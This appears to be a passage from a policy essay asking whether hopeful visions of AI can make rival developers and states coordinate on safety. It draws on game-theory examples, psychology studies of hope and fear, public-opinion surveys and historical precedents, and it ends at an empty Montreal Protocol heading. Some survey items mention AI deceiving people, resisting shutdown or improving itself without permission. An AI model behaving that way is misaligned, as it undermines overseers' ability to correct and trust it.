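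A promise to share the benefits of AI also needs enforcement. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) describe a hypothetical cooperative global project whose stakeholders are convinced that everyone will benefit. Suppose a lone racer would get 5, but a binding contract makes it give 1.5 to its careful rival. Racing alone is then worth 3.5, being careful alone is worth 1.5, and being careful is the better choice if *p* is above 1/2. The contract reduces the temptation to race and protects the developer that holds back. An essay that only describes this sharing changes neither payoff unless the rival believes that the winner will keep the promise.

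Regulation can sometimes stop a race to cut safety within one country, but it is much harder to enforce between states, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. Compliance is also difficult to check, and Askell and colleagues note that some participants in debates on autonomous weapons have cited this as a reason to reject strict rules.

States could instead threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks and others call their version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might slow the race for a while, but worry that better defences against hacking would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. The plan also requires a shared picture of what to prevent, since it works only if rivals already agree that such projects are extremely dangerous or would give the winner dominance.

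### Whether a vision can create the will to enforce

Supporters of positive visions can reply that someone has to establish inspectors and penalties. Even if a vision could not change the companies' conduct directly, it might persuade voters and governments to create institutions that would.

A small game shows why this reply is a good one. Suppose two governments could end the race between their developers with a joint inspectorate, which costs each government 1 and works only if both pay. If both pay, each gets 4 from the care their developers take, minus the 1 it paid, for a total of 3. Otherwise the race continues and each gets 2, minus 1 if it paid. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other government pays is above 1/2. If a vision raises the 4 to 6, that chance only has to be above 1/4.

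The original choice between care and racing was a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice of whether to fund inspectors is a stag hunt. A shared picture can therefore help governments build the inspectorate, even though it could not have stopped the race directly. It can help even if it makes winning alone more attractive, as long as the inspectorate can still deter racing. If the picture raises the payoff from joint success to 6 and the payoff from winning alone to 8, the average penalty for racing alone has to be more than 2, up from 1 before. If inspectors catch one racer in four, the fine has to be more than 8, up from 4.

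The same public enthusiasm could support the opposite policy. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, has "Winning the Race" in its title. Voters who believe AI will cure cancer may ask for inspectors or for more data centres. A vision builds support for enforcement only if people think the good outcome requires enforcement. For example, they might believe that nobody will be able to trust an AI doctor unless outsiders have tested it.

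Fear could also create the will to enforce. Someone who wanted only to prevent a disaster could sign the employees' letter of July 2026, and so could someone who hoped for a utopia. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics of government intervention, who suspect that it would mainly protect the largest companies from competition. Supporters could answer some of that suspicion by explaining convincingly how smaller companies would fare under the rules. This would be a more useful positive vision than another description of the cures AI might bring.

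## Does hope make people act?

Governments are more likely to pay for inspectors if voters demand them, and companies are more likely to hold back if their employees insist. Part of the case for positive visions therefore depends on how people respond to hope and fear. Amodei's remark that fear is not enough is a prediction about those responses. Psychologists have run experiments on both emotions, many of them with students or online volunteers.

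### Imagining an ideal society

The most favourable evidence comes from asking people to describe their own utopia. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando and colleagues (2018) recruited 201 Americans online. Three groups wrote about an ideal society, while a control group went straight to the questionnaire. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to do five things, such as donating to or volunteering for an organisation that supported change. The utopia groups averaged 4.76, compared with 4.34 for the control group, and were also less satisfied with present society and less inclined to think it fair.

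Psychologists often measure such a gap in standard deviations and call the result *d*. Here *d* was 0.34, so the average person who had imagined a utopia scored higher than about 63% of the control group, compared with 50% if the exercise had had no effect.

The control group hadn't written anything, so perhaps any writing about society would have had the same effect. To test this, a further experiment with 197 Americans had control groups describe an ordinary day or the society they lived in. Those who described a utopia were again more willing to act. But people who described present society first and utopia second were no more willing than the control groups. A speech that opens with today's dangers and closes with a hopeful picture uses the same order. Each group had only about 40 people, though, so the experiment should be repeated before speechwriters rely on it.

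Fernando and colleagues also report a combined effect of 0.66 for all their studies, nearly twice the experimental figure of 0.34. The combined figure includes surveys in which people who liked utopian thinking also tended to want civic action, and a survey can't show which caused the other. The experimental figure is therefore a better guide to what the exercise does.

Participants invented their own utopias, whereas readers of Amodei's essay are given his. The questionnaire also didn't record what kind of change people wanted. Two hundred people motivated to bring about different ideal societies may work against one another.

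The content of a vision of the future probably matters too. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which a total of 595 people imagined the year 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change or the legalisation of marijuana. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology and the like, and in people's character and values. Only the expectation that people would be more benevolent, meaning warmer and more moral, consistently predicted participants' present support for the change.

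The link between supporting a change and expecting it to make people kinder is only a correlation. Someone who already wants legal marijuana may for that reason imagine that it would make people kinder. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) found that people who compared a green utopia with a science-fiction one associated the green one with qualities such as warmth. If warmth is what motivates people, visions of abundance produced by machines start at a disadvantage, which is a problem for the leaders of AI companies, who mostly promise health and wealth.

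### Daydreams that make people relax

A pleasant picture of the future can also lead people to do less. In an earlier study, college students with the rosiest fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tried to explain such results. They suggest that people who enjoy a success in imagination relax as if they had already achieved it. They tested this in four experiments on American students:

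- **High heels.** 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. One group kept to the glamour, and the other went on to question it. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second.
- **A prize.** 50 students imagined that they had won $200 in an essay contest, or that winning was uncertain and things would go badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the hopeful group rated their energy at 2.18 and the others at 2.75.
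- **The coming week.** Some students imagined a week in which everything went really well, and others simply wrote down their thoughts about it. The hopeful group felt less energetic, at 2.27 against 3.00, and a week later the 40 students who returned gave the same pattern for how well they had coped.
- **Thirst.** 80 students ate salty crackers, and half of them then got water. Each imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Blood pressure fell by 7.1 points when students who had drunk imagined the A, and by 4.5 when thirsty students imagined the water. The other two groups showed no significant fall.

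The thirst experiment suggests that a fantasy relaxes people most when it satisfies a strong desire they have at that moment. If this is also true of hopeful stories about AI, a story about a cure for cancer might be most relaxing for the people who care most about curing it.

The effects are mostly modest, and the evidence that they last is weak. In the experiment on the coming week, six of the 23 students in the hopeful group failed to return, compared with three of the 26 others, so the students who returned in each group may have differed in other ways. The average scores for the week, 5.74 and 6.57, also look strangely high for a seven-point scale, given how much the answers varied. Still, a later review, *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019), also concludes that indulging in positive fantasies makes people happy but leads to low effort and little success.

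Fernando and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own results. Someone who imagines an ideal society may automatically notice how far the present one falls short, whereas someone who imagines an ideal week may just enjoy it. If they are right, a vision of AI that presents the good future as coming anyway is more likely to make readers relax. Altman's account of a gentle takeoff that has already begun carries this risk, as does Amodei's view that markets will deliver many of the benefits whatever he writes.

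Kappes and Oettingen add that positive fantasies may help with very easy tasks, such as returning a prepaid postcard or accepting a free trial of cable television. A hopeful essay might therefore persuade someone to sign a petition but fail to keep an engineer motivated through years of difficult safety research.

### Pairing the wish with its obstacle

Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*, in which a person imagines a wish coming true and then imagines what stands in its way. A student might picture a good exam result and then a party the night before. Having identified the obstacle, the student can see what to do next. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) studied people who had to give a talk in front of a camera, and concluded that mental contrasting gives people the energy to commit to a goal when they expect to succeed.

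*Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) describes how contrasting a desired future with the obstacles to it ties people's commitment to their expectations of success. People who decide that they can't get past an obstacle have good reason to give up. A reader who pictures a world of safe AI, and then thinks about the rivalry between the United States and China, may conclude that an agreement is hopeless. Evidence that inspectors could verify an agreement would motivate that reader more than a brighter picture of the future.

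The same research found that people can also imagine a future they fear and then contrast it with what is pleasant about the present. A smoker, for example, might imagine lung disease and then the enjoyment of the next cigarette. This counts against the strong claim, because it means people can commit to a goal without picturing a hopeful future.

### When fear works

Supporters of positive visions say that frightened people freeze or give up. Researchers have tested this many times with *fear appeals*, messages that warn people what will happen if they ignore advice. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a *d* of 0.29, close to the effect of imagining a utopia on civic intentions. The researchers identified no circumstances in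 which fear backfired.

Fear appeals worked better when they described a severe threat that the audience was vulnerable to and told people they could do something about it. They also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting habit. An earlier synthesis found that strong fear made people most defensive when they had little confidence in the remedy. So some frightened people do stop listening, but their lack of confidence in the remedy seems to be as much the cause as the fear.

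Researchers still disagree about how useful fear is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* mentions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes it doesn't work. Researchers also have much less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination when the flipchart they saw included a fear appeal.

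Warnings about AI often lack the believable remedy that makes a fear appeal effective. A clinic can offer a frightened person an appointment, but someone frightened by AI can do little alone except write to a politician, give money or change jobs. Slowing AI development would also take years of effort, and fear appeals work less well for repeated actions. This gives Amodei's remark some support, but an inspection law would supply a remedy more directly than a description of abundance would.

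### Hope against fear on climate change

Climate change resembles the AI problem in that it is global, its worst effects lie in the future, and nobody can solve it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned each person at random to one of these or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They collected the data between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*.

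| Outcome | Measure | Most effective message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, such as that climate change is a serious threat, rated from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Policy support | Nine policies, such as carbon taxes, rated from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate fact on social media | Arousing negative emotions | +12.1% |
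| Effort | Up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, each of which paid for a real tree | None | No increase, and several decreases |

No message worked best on every measure. The message that aroused negative emotions was the most effective at getting people to share information, but people who received it planted fewer trees. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, so fear can backfire with a doubtful audience. An appeal to work together, which resembles a call for coordination, also reduced tree planting.

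The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five other messages appeared to increase planting, though some of the decreases remained. The planting task is still a useful warning because it was the only outcome that demanded real effort, and the only one that no message improved in the main analysis.

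None of the 11 messages simply described an attractive future. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) did test this, in an experiment with 7,624 American adults and 17 exercises. Some participants imagined themselves in a bad future that people could have prevented, and others in a good future that climate action had brought about. Two more groups imagined a fictional character in the same situations. Everyone then said how much more or less they intended to do 12 things, including driving, donating and volunteering.

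In the most direct comparison of hope and fear in these studies, fear raised intentions more. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised them more than any other exercise, and imagining a character there also raised them. Neither version of the good-future exercise was among the six that clearly raised intentions.

In the second most effective exercise, people wrote to a child they knew about their efforts to leave the child a habitable planet. They felt more anger, hope and determination, so hope may still have contributed to the result. Planning a particular action, including its obstacles and how to overcome them, also raised people's intentions to act. Sinclair and colleagues adapted that exercise from mental contrasting. Telling people how much various actions would reduce emissions convinced them that the actions mattered but did not make them more willing to act.

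All the participants already believed in climate change, and the sample contained more liberals than conservatives. Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions. They compared each exercise with the control group, so it is uncertain how much the effects of hope and fear differ. A loss of control over AI may also be harder to imagine than floods and heatwaves, which people have seen.

### Messages about AI

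Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested messages about AI itself in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. So warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from present harms, as some critics had feared they would.

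Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions about AI's risks but not their actions. No published experiment appears to have compared how hopeful and alarming messages about AI affect whether people donate, volunteer or contact a politician. The claim that hope about AI makes people act on safety therefore depends on mixed evidence from other subjects.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether hope makes people act. They could give each participant a hopeful text, an alarming one, one that pairs the hope with its main obstacle, or a neutral one. Each participant would then receive $10 to keep or to divide between a group campaigning for safety tests and a group campaigning for faster development. The researchers would need about 390 people per text, or roughly 1,570 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the texts.

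### Safer AI or faster AI?

The choice between two campaigns matters because a person can be very hopeful about AI and want companies to build it as quickly as possible. Suppose pressing ahead carries a 10% chance of disaster, and a year's delay for testing would halve that risk. Two people each rate the gain from a good outcome and the loss from a disaster at 10. One is healthy and would lose only 2% of the gain by waiting a year. The other is a patient who might die before AI produces a cure, and would lose 10% of it. Both then read an inspiring essay that raises their rating of the gain to 12.

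| Person | Gain from a good outcome | Value of pressing ahead | Value of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, before the essay | 10 | 8.00 | 8.81 | Delay |
| Healthy, after the essay | 12 | 9.80 | 10.67 | Delay |
| Patient, before the essay | 10 | 8.00 | 8.05 | Delay |
| Patient, after the essay | 12 | 9.80 | 9.76 | Press ahead |

The essay makes the healthy person slightly keener on delay, because they now have more to protect, but makes the patient want to press ahead, because they now have more to lose by waiting. A warning that raised the loss from disaster to 12 and left the gain at 10 would make both of them keener on delay. These numbers are invented, but they show why more enthusiasm for AI need not increase support for safety. The example also depends on people believing that the tests would work. If delay did nothing to reduce the risk, hope would only make waiting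 seem like a greater loss.

Research on health suggests that hopeful messages would work better if they made precautions attractive. A 2012 meta-analysis found that messages about the benefits of a precaution, such as giving up smoking, encouraged it more than messages about the harm of neglecting it. The equivalent for AI would be to praise safety tests for what they make possible, such as an AI doctor that patients can trust. Most of the company leaders' visions instead describe the benefits of AI itself, which gives people little reason to support precautions.

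### From individuals to companies and governments

Most of these experiments measured people's answers soon after they had read or written something. Only the students who imagined their coming week reported back later, after seven days. Developers and governments would have to spend years making sacrifices for safety, but people who feel inspired in the laboratory may forget the exercise within a month.

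Incentives can also outweigh feelings. The head of an AI company might lose customers or researchers to a rival by acting on their hopes, a risk none of the participants faced.

Employees and voters can still influence companies and governments, and a small change in their attitudes might matter where opinion is evenly divided. But a rise of 2.6 points on a scale of policy support does not mean 2.6% more voters, because some people may support a policy a little more strongly without changing their vote or writing to anyone.

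The experiments also treated participants one at a time, so they tested motivation, not coordination. To test coordination, researchers could ask pairs of strangers to play a stag hunt for real money. Some pairs would read a hopeful text in private, some would read it together, and some would read a plain reminder together that both gain by cooperating. If reading the hopeful text together increased cooperation but reading it in private didn't, the benefit would come from common knowledge. If the plain reminder worked equally well, the hopeful content would be unnecessary.

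## Do people agree on what a good future with AI would be?

Rivals can share a picture of the future only if they agree about an ideal, and Popper thought people agree much more easily about evils. Several organisations have now asked large numbers of people what they hope for and fear from AI, so his claim can be checked. A fair test needs the same people to judge hopes and fears on the same scale, because otherwise any difference in the answers may come from the questions.

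### Hopes and fears on the same scale

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to a fair test. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, pollsters asked 2,000 American adults about two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI far outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work. Respondents said whether each listed benefit was a good or bad reason to develop the technology, and whether each listed risk was a good or bad reason not to. The averages below give every item equal weight.

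| List | Average "good reason" | Highest | Lowest | Average "bad reason" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of expert-level AI | 68% | 83%, curing diseases | 57%, new institutions for cooperation | 13% |
| Risks of expert-level AI | 62% | 64%, systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 59%, systems improving without permission | 22% |
| Benefits of superhuman AI | 60% | 67%, solving major scientific challenges | 53%, expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 18% |
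| Risks of superhuman AI | 65% | 66%, human extinction and loss of control | 61%, transformation of society and values | 23% |

People agreed more about the benefits of expert-level AI than about its risks, the opposite of what one would expect from Popper. For superhuman AI, more people accepted the risks as good reasons, but more also rejected them.

The survey's results on specific benefits give more support to Popper's view that people agree more easily on removing concrete evils than on pursuing ideals. Curing diseases had the widest support in the survey. Support was much lower for expanding human consciousness or settling space, which are closer to ideals. "Ending disease, aging, and death" was considered a good reason to develop superhuman AI by 58%, 25 points fewer than for curing diseases, and 22% called it a bad reason, compared with 8% for curing diseases.

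The extra ambition of ending ageing and death probably put people off. Those two items referred to different kinds of AI, which could also explain the gap. But "competing with other countries" was on both lists of benefits, and its support barely changed, from 60% to 59%. Faster economic growth is one exception to the pattern. It removes no particular evil, but 70% thought it a good reason, compared with 65% for eliminating dangerous jobs.

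The 23% who called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI presumably don't want extinction, but they may think it won't happen or that stopping development wouldn't prevent it. People don't have the same dispute about present evils such as disease.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and respondents read its descriptions of the technology before answering. Those descriptions may have raised the figures for risk, so differences within each list are more reliable than differences between the lists.

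### Surveys that measure hopes and fears differently

Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities with 36%. They could also select any number of worries from a list of 20 harms, and 64% chose job loss, 56% people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% misinformation.

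Anthropic warns that the survey's figures for hopes and fears aren't comparable, so they don't show that more Americans fear job loss than hope for cures. Respondents could choose only three of the 17 benefits, so the average benefit would get only about 18% even if everyone wanted all of them. The survey is better evidence of agreement between groups. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

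Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that a version of its Claude model conducted with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during a week in December 2025. The model asked each user, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and later asked whether people could develop AI in ways that went against the user's vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

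The most common wish was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing life (13.5%). Claude sorted users' main wishes into nine categories, and two users picked at random would have about a 12% chance of being in the same one. But Anthropic thinks most of these wishes come down to a few basic desires, for more time, autonomy and personal connection, while people's concerns were more varied.

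This is weak evidence against Popper, because Claude assigned each user only one main wish but recorded every concern they mentioned, an average of 2.3. The question also asked what AI would do "for you", so most people described a better life for themselves and not an ideal society. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve social problems such as disease or poverty. A father in Mexico and a manager in Denmark may both want more time with their families and still vote for opposite parties. All the respondents had also chosen to use Claude.

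Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that about half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Two people who say they are concerned may fear different things, so these answers can't show whether fears unite people more than hopes do. They do suggest that a hopeful essay about AI would meet a more worried audience in Italy than in South Korea.

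### Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came closer to testing Popper's claim about whole societies. He collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate them out of 5. None of the descriptions averaged as high as 4, he reported in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021).

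Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia tend to fail in three ways:

- **They sound dull**, because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships and jokes, from conflict and difficulty.
- **They sound homogeneous**, because a writer who describes daily life in detail has to choose a particular way of living, which will suit only some readers. If everyone seems to live that way, readers suspect that somebody is forcing them.
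- **They sound alien**, because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily list, and they notice when these are missing.

Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. To him, each sentence of a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on life today, but when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

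A writer can avoid this by promising freedom and leaving out the details. The highest-rated description in the survey did so. It resembled Nozick's framework, with people free to do whatever they wanted if they did not interfere with others, and everyone able to afford what they needed. A utopia focused on government was rated very poorly, even though most respondents were on the political left. But Karnofsky thinks the free version is hard to picture and so not very compelling. Process visions of AI have the same problem.

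The same people readily agreed on individual features of a good society. In a companion post, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports average ratings of at least 4.5 for "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender. All three describe the removal of an evil, as Popper would predict.

However, a full description of a utopia would probably be less popular than its individual features, even if people agreed about ideals as much as they do about evils. Suppose a utopia has ten features, and each person independently has a 90% chance of liking each one. Only about 35% of people would like all ten. A fairer test would compare single evils with single ideals, as the Future of Life Institute's list of benefits partly does.

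Karnofsky also describes the least controversial utopia he can think of, a world like the present one but without cancer. He thinks everyone would accept it but nobody would find it inspiring. He suggests also removing other plainly bad things, such as hunger and violence. Eliminating Popper's concrete evils would then become a positive vision, though it would leave largely open how people would live afterwards.

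### Two futures without cancer

Agreement on curing disease can hide disagreement about nearly everything else. The two visions below are invented, except for the choice between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes, which comes from a survey.

| Question | A society of workers | A society of leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | AI has ended cancer and dementia | AI has ended cancer and dementia |
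| Work | Everyone has a right to a job with short hours | Everyone gets an income, and few people work |
| Equality | People earn more for skill and effort | Everyone gets an equal share of AI's profits |
| Enhancement | Doctors restore normal health and stop there | Anyone may live for centuries or expand their mind |
| Religion | Religious communities may keep AI out of their schools | Every child has the same AI tutor |
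| AI systems | They are property, and owners may delete them | Some have a legal right not to be deleted |
| Government | Elected politicians make the decisions | An AI system makes most decisions |

People who want a society of workers and people who want a society of leisure could fund the same cancer laboratory today. But they would disagree if a hospital wanted to replace its nurses with machines. The first group would forbid it to protect the nurses' jobs, while the second would welcome it because, in their vision, the wealth that machines create pays everyone's income. The two groups would disagree again if the laboratory discovered that its cancer drug also let healthy people live to 200.

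In *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, reports how 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and a "Guaranteed Income Society". Of these, 52% preferred jobs and 39% preferred income. Their reasons also differed widely. Three quarters of participants in Indonesia, but only 10% of Buddhist participants, agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence. The participants were mostly young and all had internet access, so these figures do not represent whole countries.

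How people want AI's wealth shared also depends on who would distribute it. Asked what they wanted for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of the project's participants chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. The project's tentative explanation is that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. A vision that promised "free healthcare for all" could therefore win support from people who would oppose the institution needed to deliver it.

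People also disagree about the status and role of AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on seven surveys in 2025, found that about a third of people believe their AI might be conscious, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the later survey, 38% thought AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives, and 28% disagreed. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China.

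People who disagree about which society would be better still share a reason to test powerful AI systems now, because neither society is possible if people lose control of AI while building it. They are less likely to cooperate if a safety agreement also decides who will own the systems, because that decision would favour one vision over the other.

### What governments promise

Governments use similar words for what they want from AI. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, diplomats discussed how to make AI "a force for dignity, opportunity, and progress", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). Like "AI should benefit everyone", this phrase doesn't commit governments to any particular action.

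Governments' plans differ more. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises a golden age of human flourishing and aims for American dominance of the technology. It recommends fewer regulations, more data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days later, also promises that AI will benefit humanity, but it calls for cooperation through the United Nations, respect for each state's sovereignty, and help for developing countries.

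The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy focuses on development. It calls for using AI to improve farming, health and education, and for African countries to build up their own skills, data and computing infrastructure. Lacina Koné runs Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations. He said in Geneva that people want "better jobs, better health, better education and public services" rather than better AI, according to ITU, the UN agency for digital technology.

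All three plans promise prosperity, but they conflict over who will control the technology that produces it. The United States wants other countries to depend on American systems, and China wants rules that would make it harder for the United States to exclude it. African governments don't want to depend entirely on either country. An African health ministry could see an American AI doctor as progress for health but a setback for independence. The United States and China would still disagree about chips even if they signed a statement that AI should make everyone healthier.

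### Evils are disputed too

People who worry about AI worry about different things. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, which preceded the Geneva meeting, the AI ethics scholar Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She wanted governments to treat AI as a product whose makers are liable for the harm it does. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, 66% of respondents thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

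That figure was 79% among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 48% among those who knew least. This 31-point gap is wider than the gap for any of the benefits. But the knowledge test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who already thought AI was dangerous were more likely to get those questions right, so the test partly measured how worried they were.

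In Anthropic's interviews, 6.7% of people raised extinction or loss of control, while 22.3% mentioned jobs and the economy. People disagree partly about whether job loss will happen. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, but 28% expected it to make them easier to find. Fears also varied by region. In Anthropic's interviews, 17% of users in Western Europe worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia, where people were more concerned about losing the ability to think for themselves.

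Some of these fears have opposite remedies. Among Anthropic's users, 13.6% worried about misinformation, while 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, for instance by filters that treat adults like children. A company that blocks false political claims may reassure someone in the first group but look like a censor to someone in the second. Popper's advice to begin with the most urgent evil does not settle their disagreement, because each sees the other's remedy as part of the problem.

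People who agree on a danger may not agree on what to do about it, but likely American voters largely agree on some safeguards for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 of them, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Responses barely differed by party.

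But voters' support for a ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, depended on the alternative:

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban has much in common with the statement that 82% accepted, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could quote this survey. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. That result would be more informative if voters could also have chosen mandatory standards.

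Campaigners can overstate agreement in other ways. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Yet the institute's own survey classed 16% of adults as favouring continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions. People can also oppose unregulated development without opposing the technology itself.

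The statement Tegmark was promoting is still one of the better pieces of evidence for Popper's view. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck among the signatories. Bannon and Rice would be unlikely to agree on what an ideal America looks like, but they could agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Signing required little of them, however, since neither runs a company that would have to stop developing it.

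## What has brought rival companies and governments to act together

Cases where rivals changed their behaviour or gave something up are better evidence of what brings them together than a list of signatures. Each case may have begun with a shared hope, a recognised harm, or an incentive such as money, market access or the threat of a law. Most cases contain some of each, and an earlier event may not have caused a later one.

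### The semiconductor roadmap

In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. Fourteen American chip makers responded in 1987 by forming a research consortium, Sematech, with government money. In 1992 their trade association gathered engineers from competing firms to write a roadmap. It set targets for how small the features on a chip should be over the next 15 years and listed the machines and materials factories would need. Associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s.

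The semiconductor roadmap is probably the best precedent for a shared picture that coordinates competitors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. The engineers who wrote the roadmap turned this observation, known as Moore's law, into dates. A supplier does not want to finish a new machine two years before chip makers have the chemicals to use it, and a chip maker does not want to build a factory before the machines exist. Each company needed to know when the others would be ready, so a published date gave them all something to plan around, even if it was slightly wrong.

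But the companies all wanted smaller chips, and whoever made them early could sell them first. They treated the dates as targets to beat, and later editions moved some of the dates forward. If AI companies shared such a schedule, they would probably go faster. The American chip firms also had an incentive to cooperate before they had a shared picture of the future, since they began working together when they were losing to Japan. By the last edition in 2016, only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips, and they had less reason to share their plans.

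American law is also more favorable to joint research than to agreements to hold back a product. Congress reduced the legal risk of research consortia in 1984, but competitors who agree to withhold a product may look like a cartel.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

All 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in September 2015. The 17 goals and their 169 targets set out a positive vision for 2030, but governments report on their own progress and face no penalty for missing a target.

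*Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann, Sénit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' effects. It found that the goals had mainly changed how governments, companies and campaigners talk about development. Governments had only occasionally changed laws, created institutions or moved money because of the goals, and they tended to pick the goals that suited their existing plans. The studies cover the goals' first few years, so they may have missed slower effects.

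The UN's *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025* classed 35% of the targets it could assess as on track or making moderate progress. Nearly half were moving too slowly, and 18% had fallen below their 2015 level. These figures measure progress, which a pandemic and several wars would have held back whatever governments thought of the goals. In March 2025 the United States told the General Assembly that it rejected the goals, which it had helped to adopt in 2015.

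This record shows that nearly every government in the world can accept a picture of the future and then do little about it. It would be unfair to blame their inaction on the goals being hopeful. Many of the targets name concrete evils, such as hunger and deaths in childbirth, so Popper would have approved of much of the list. A list of harms with no money or penalties attached might have done no better.

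### The Montreal Protocol

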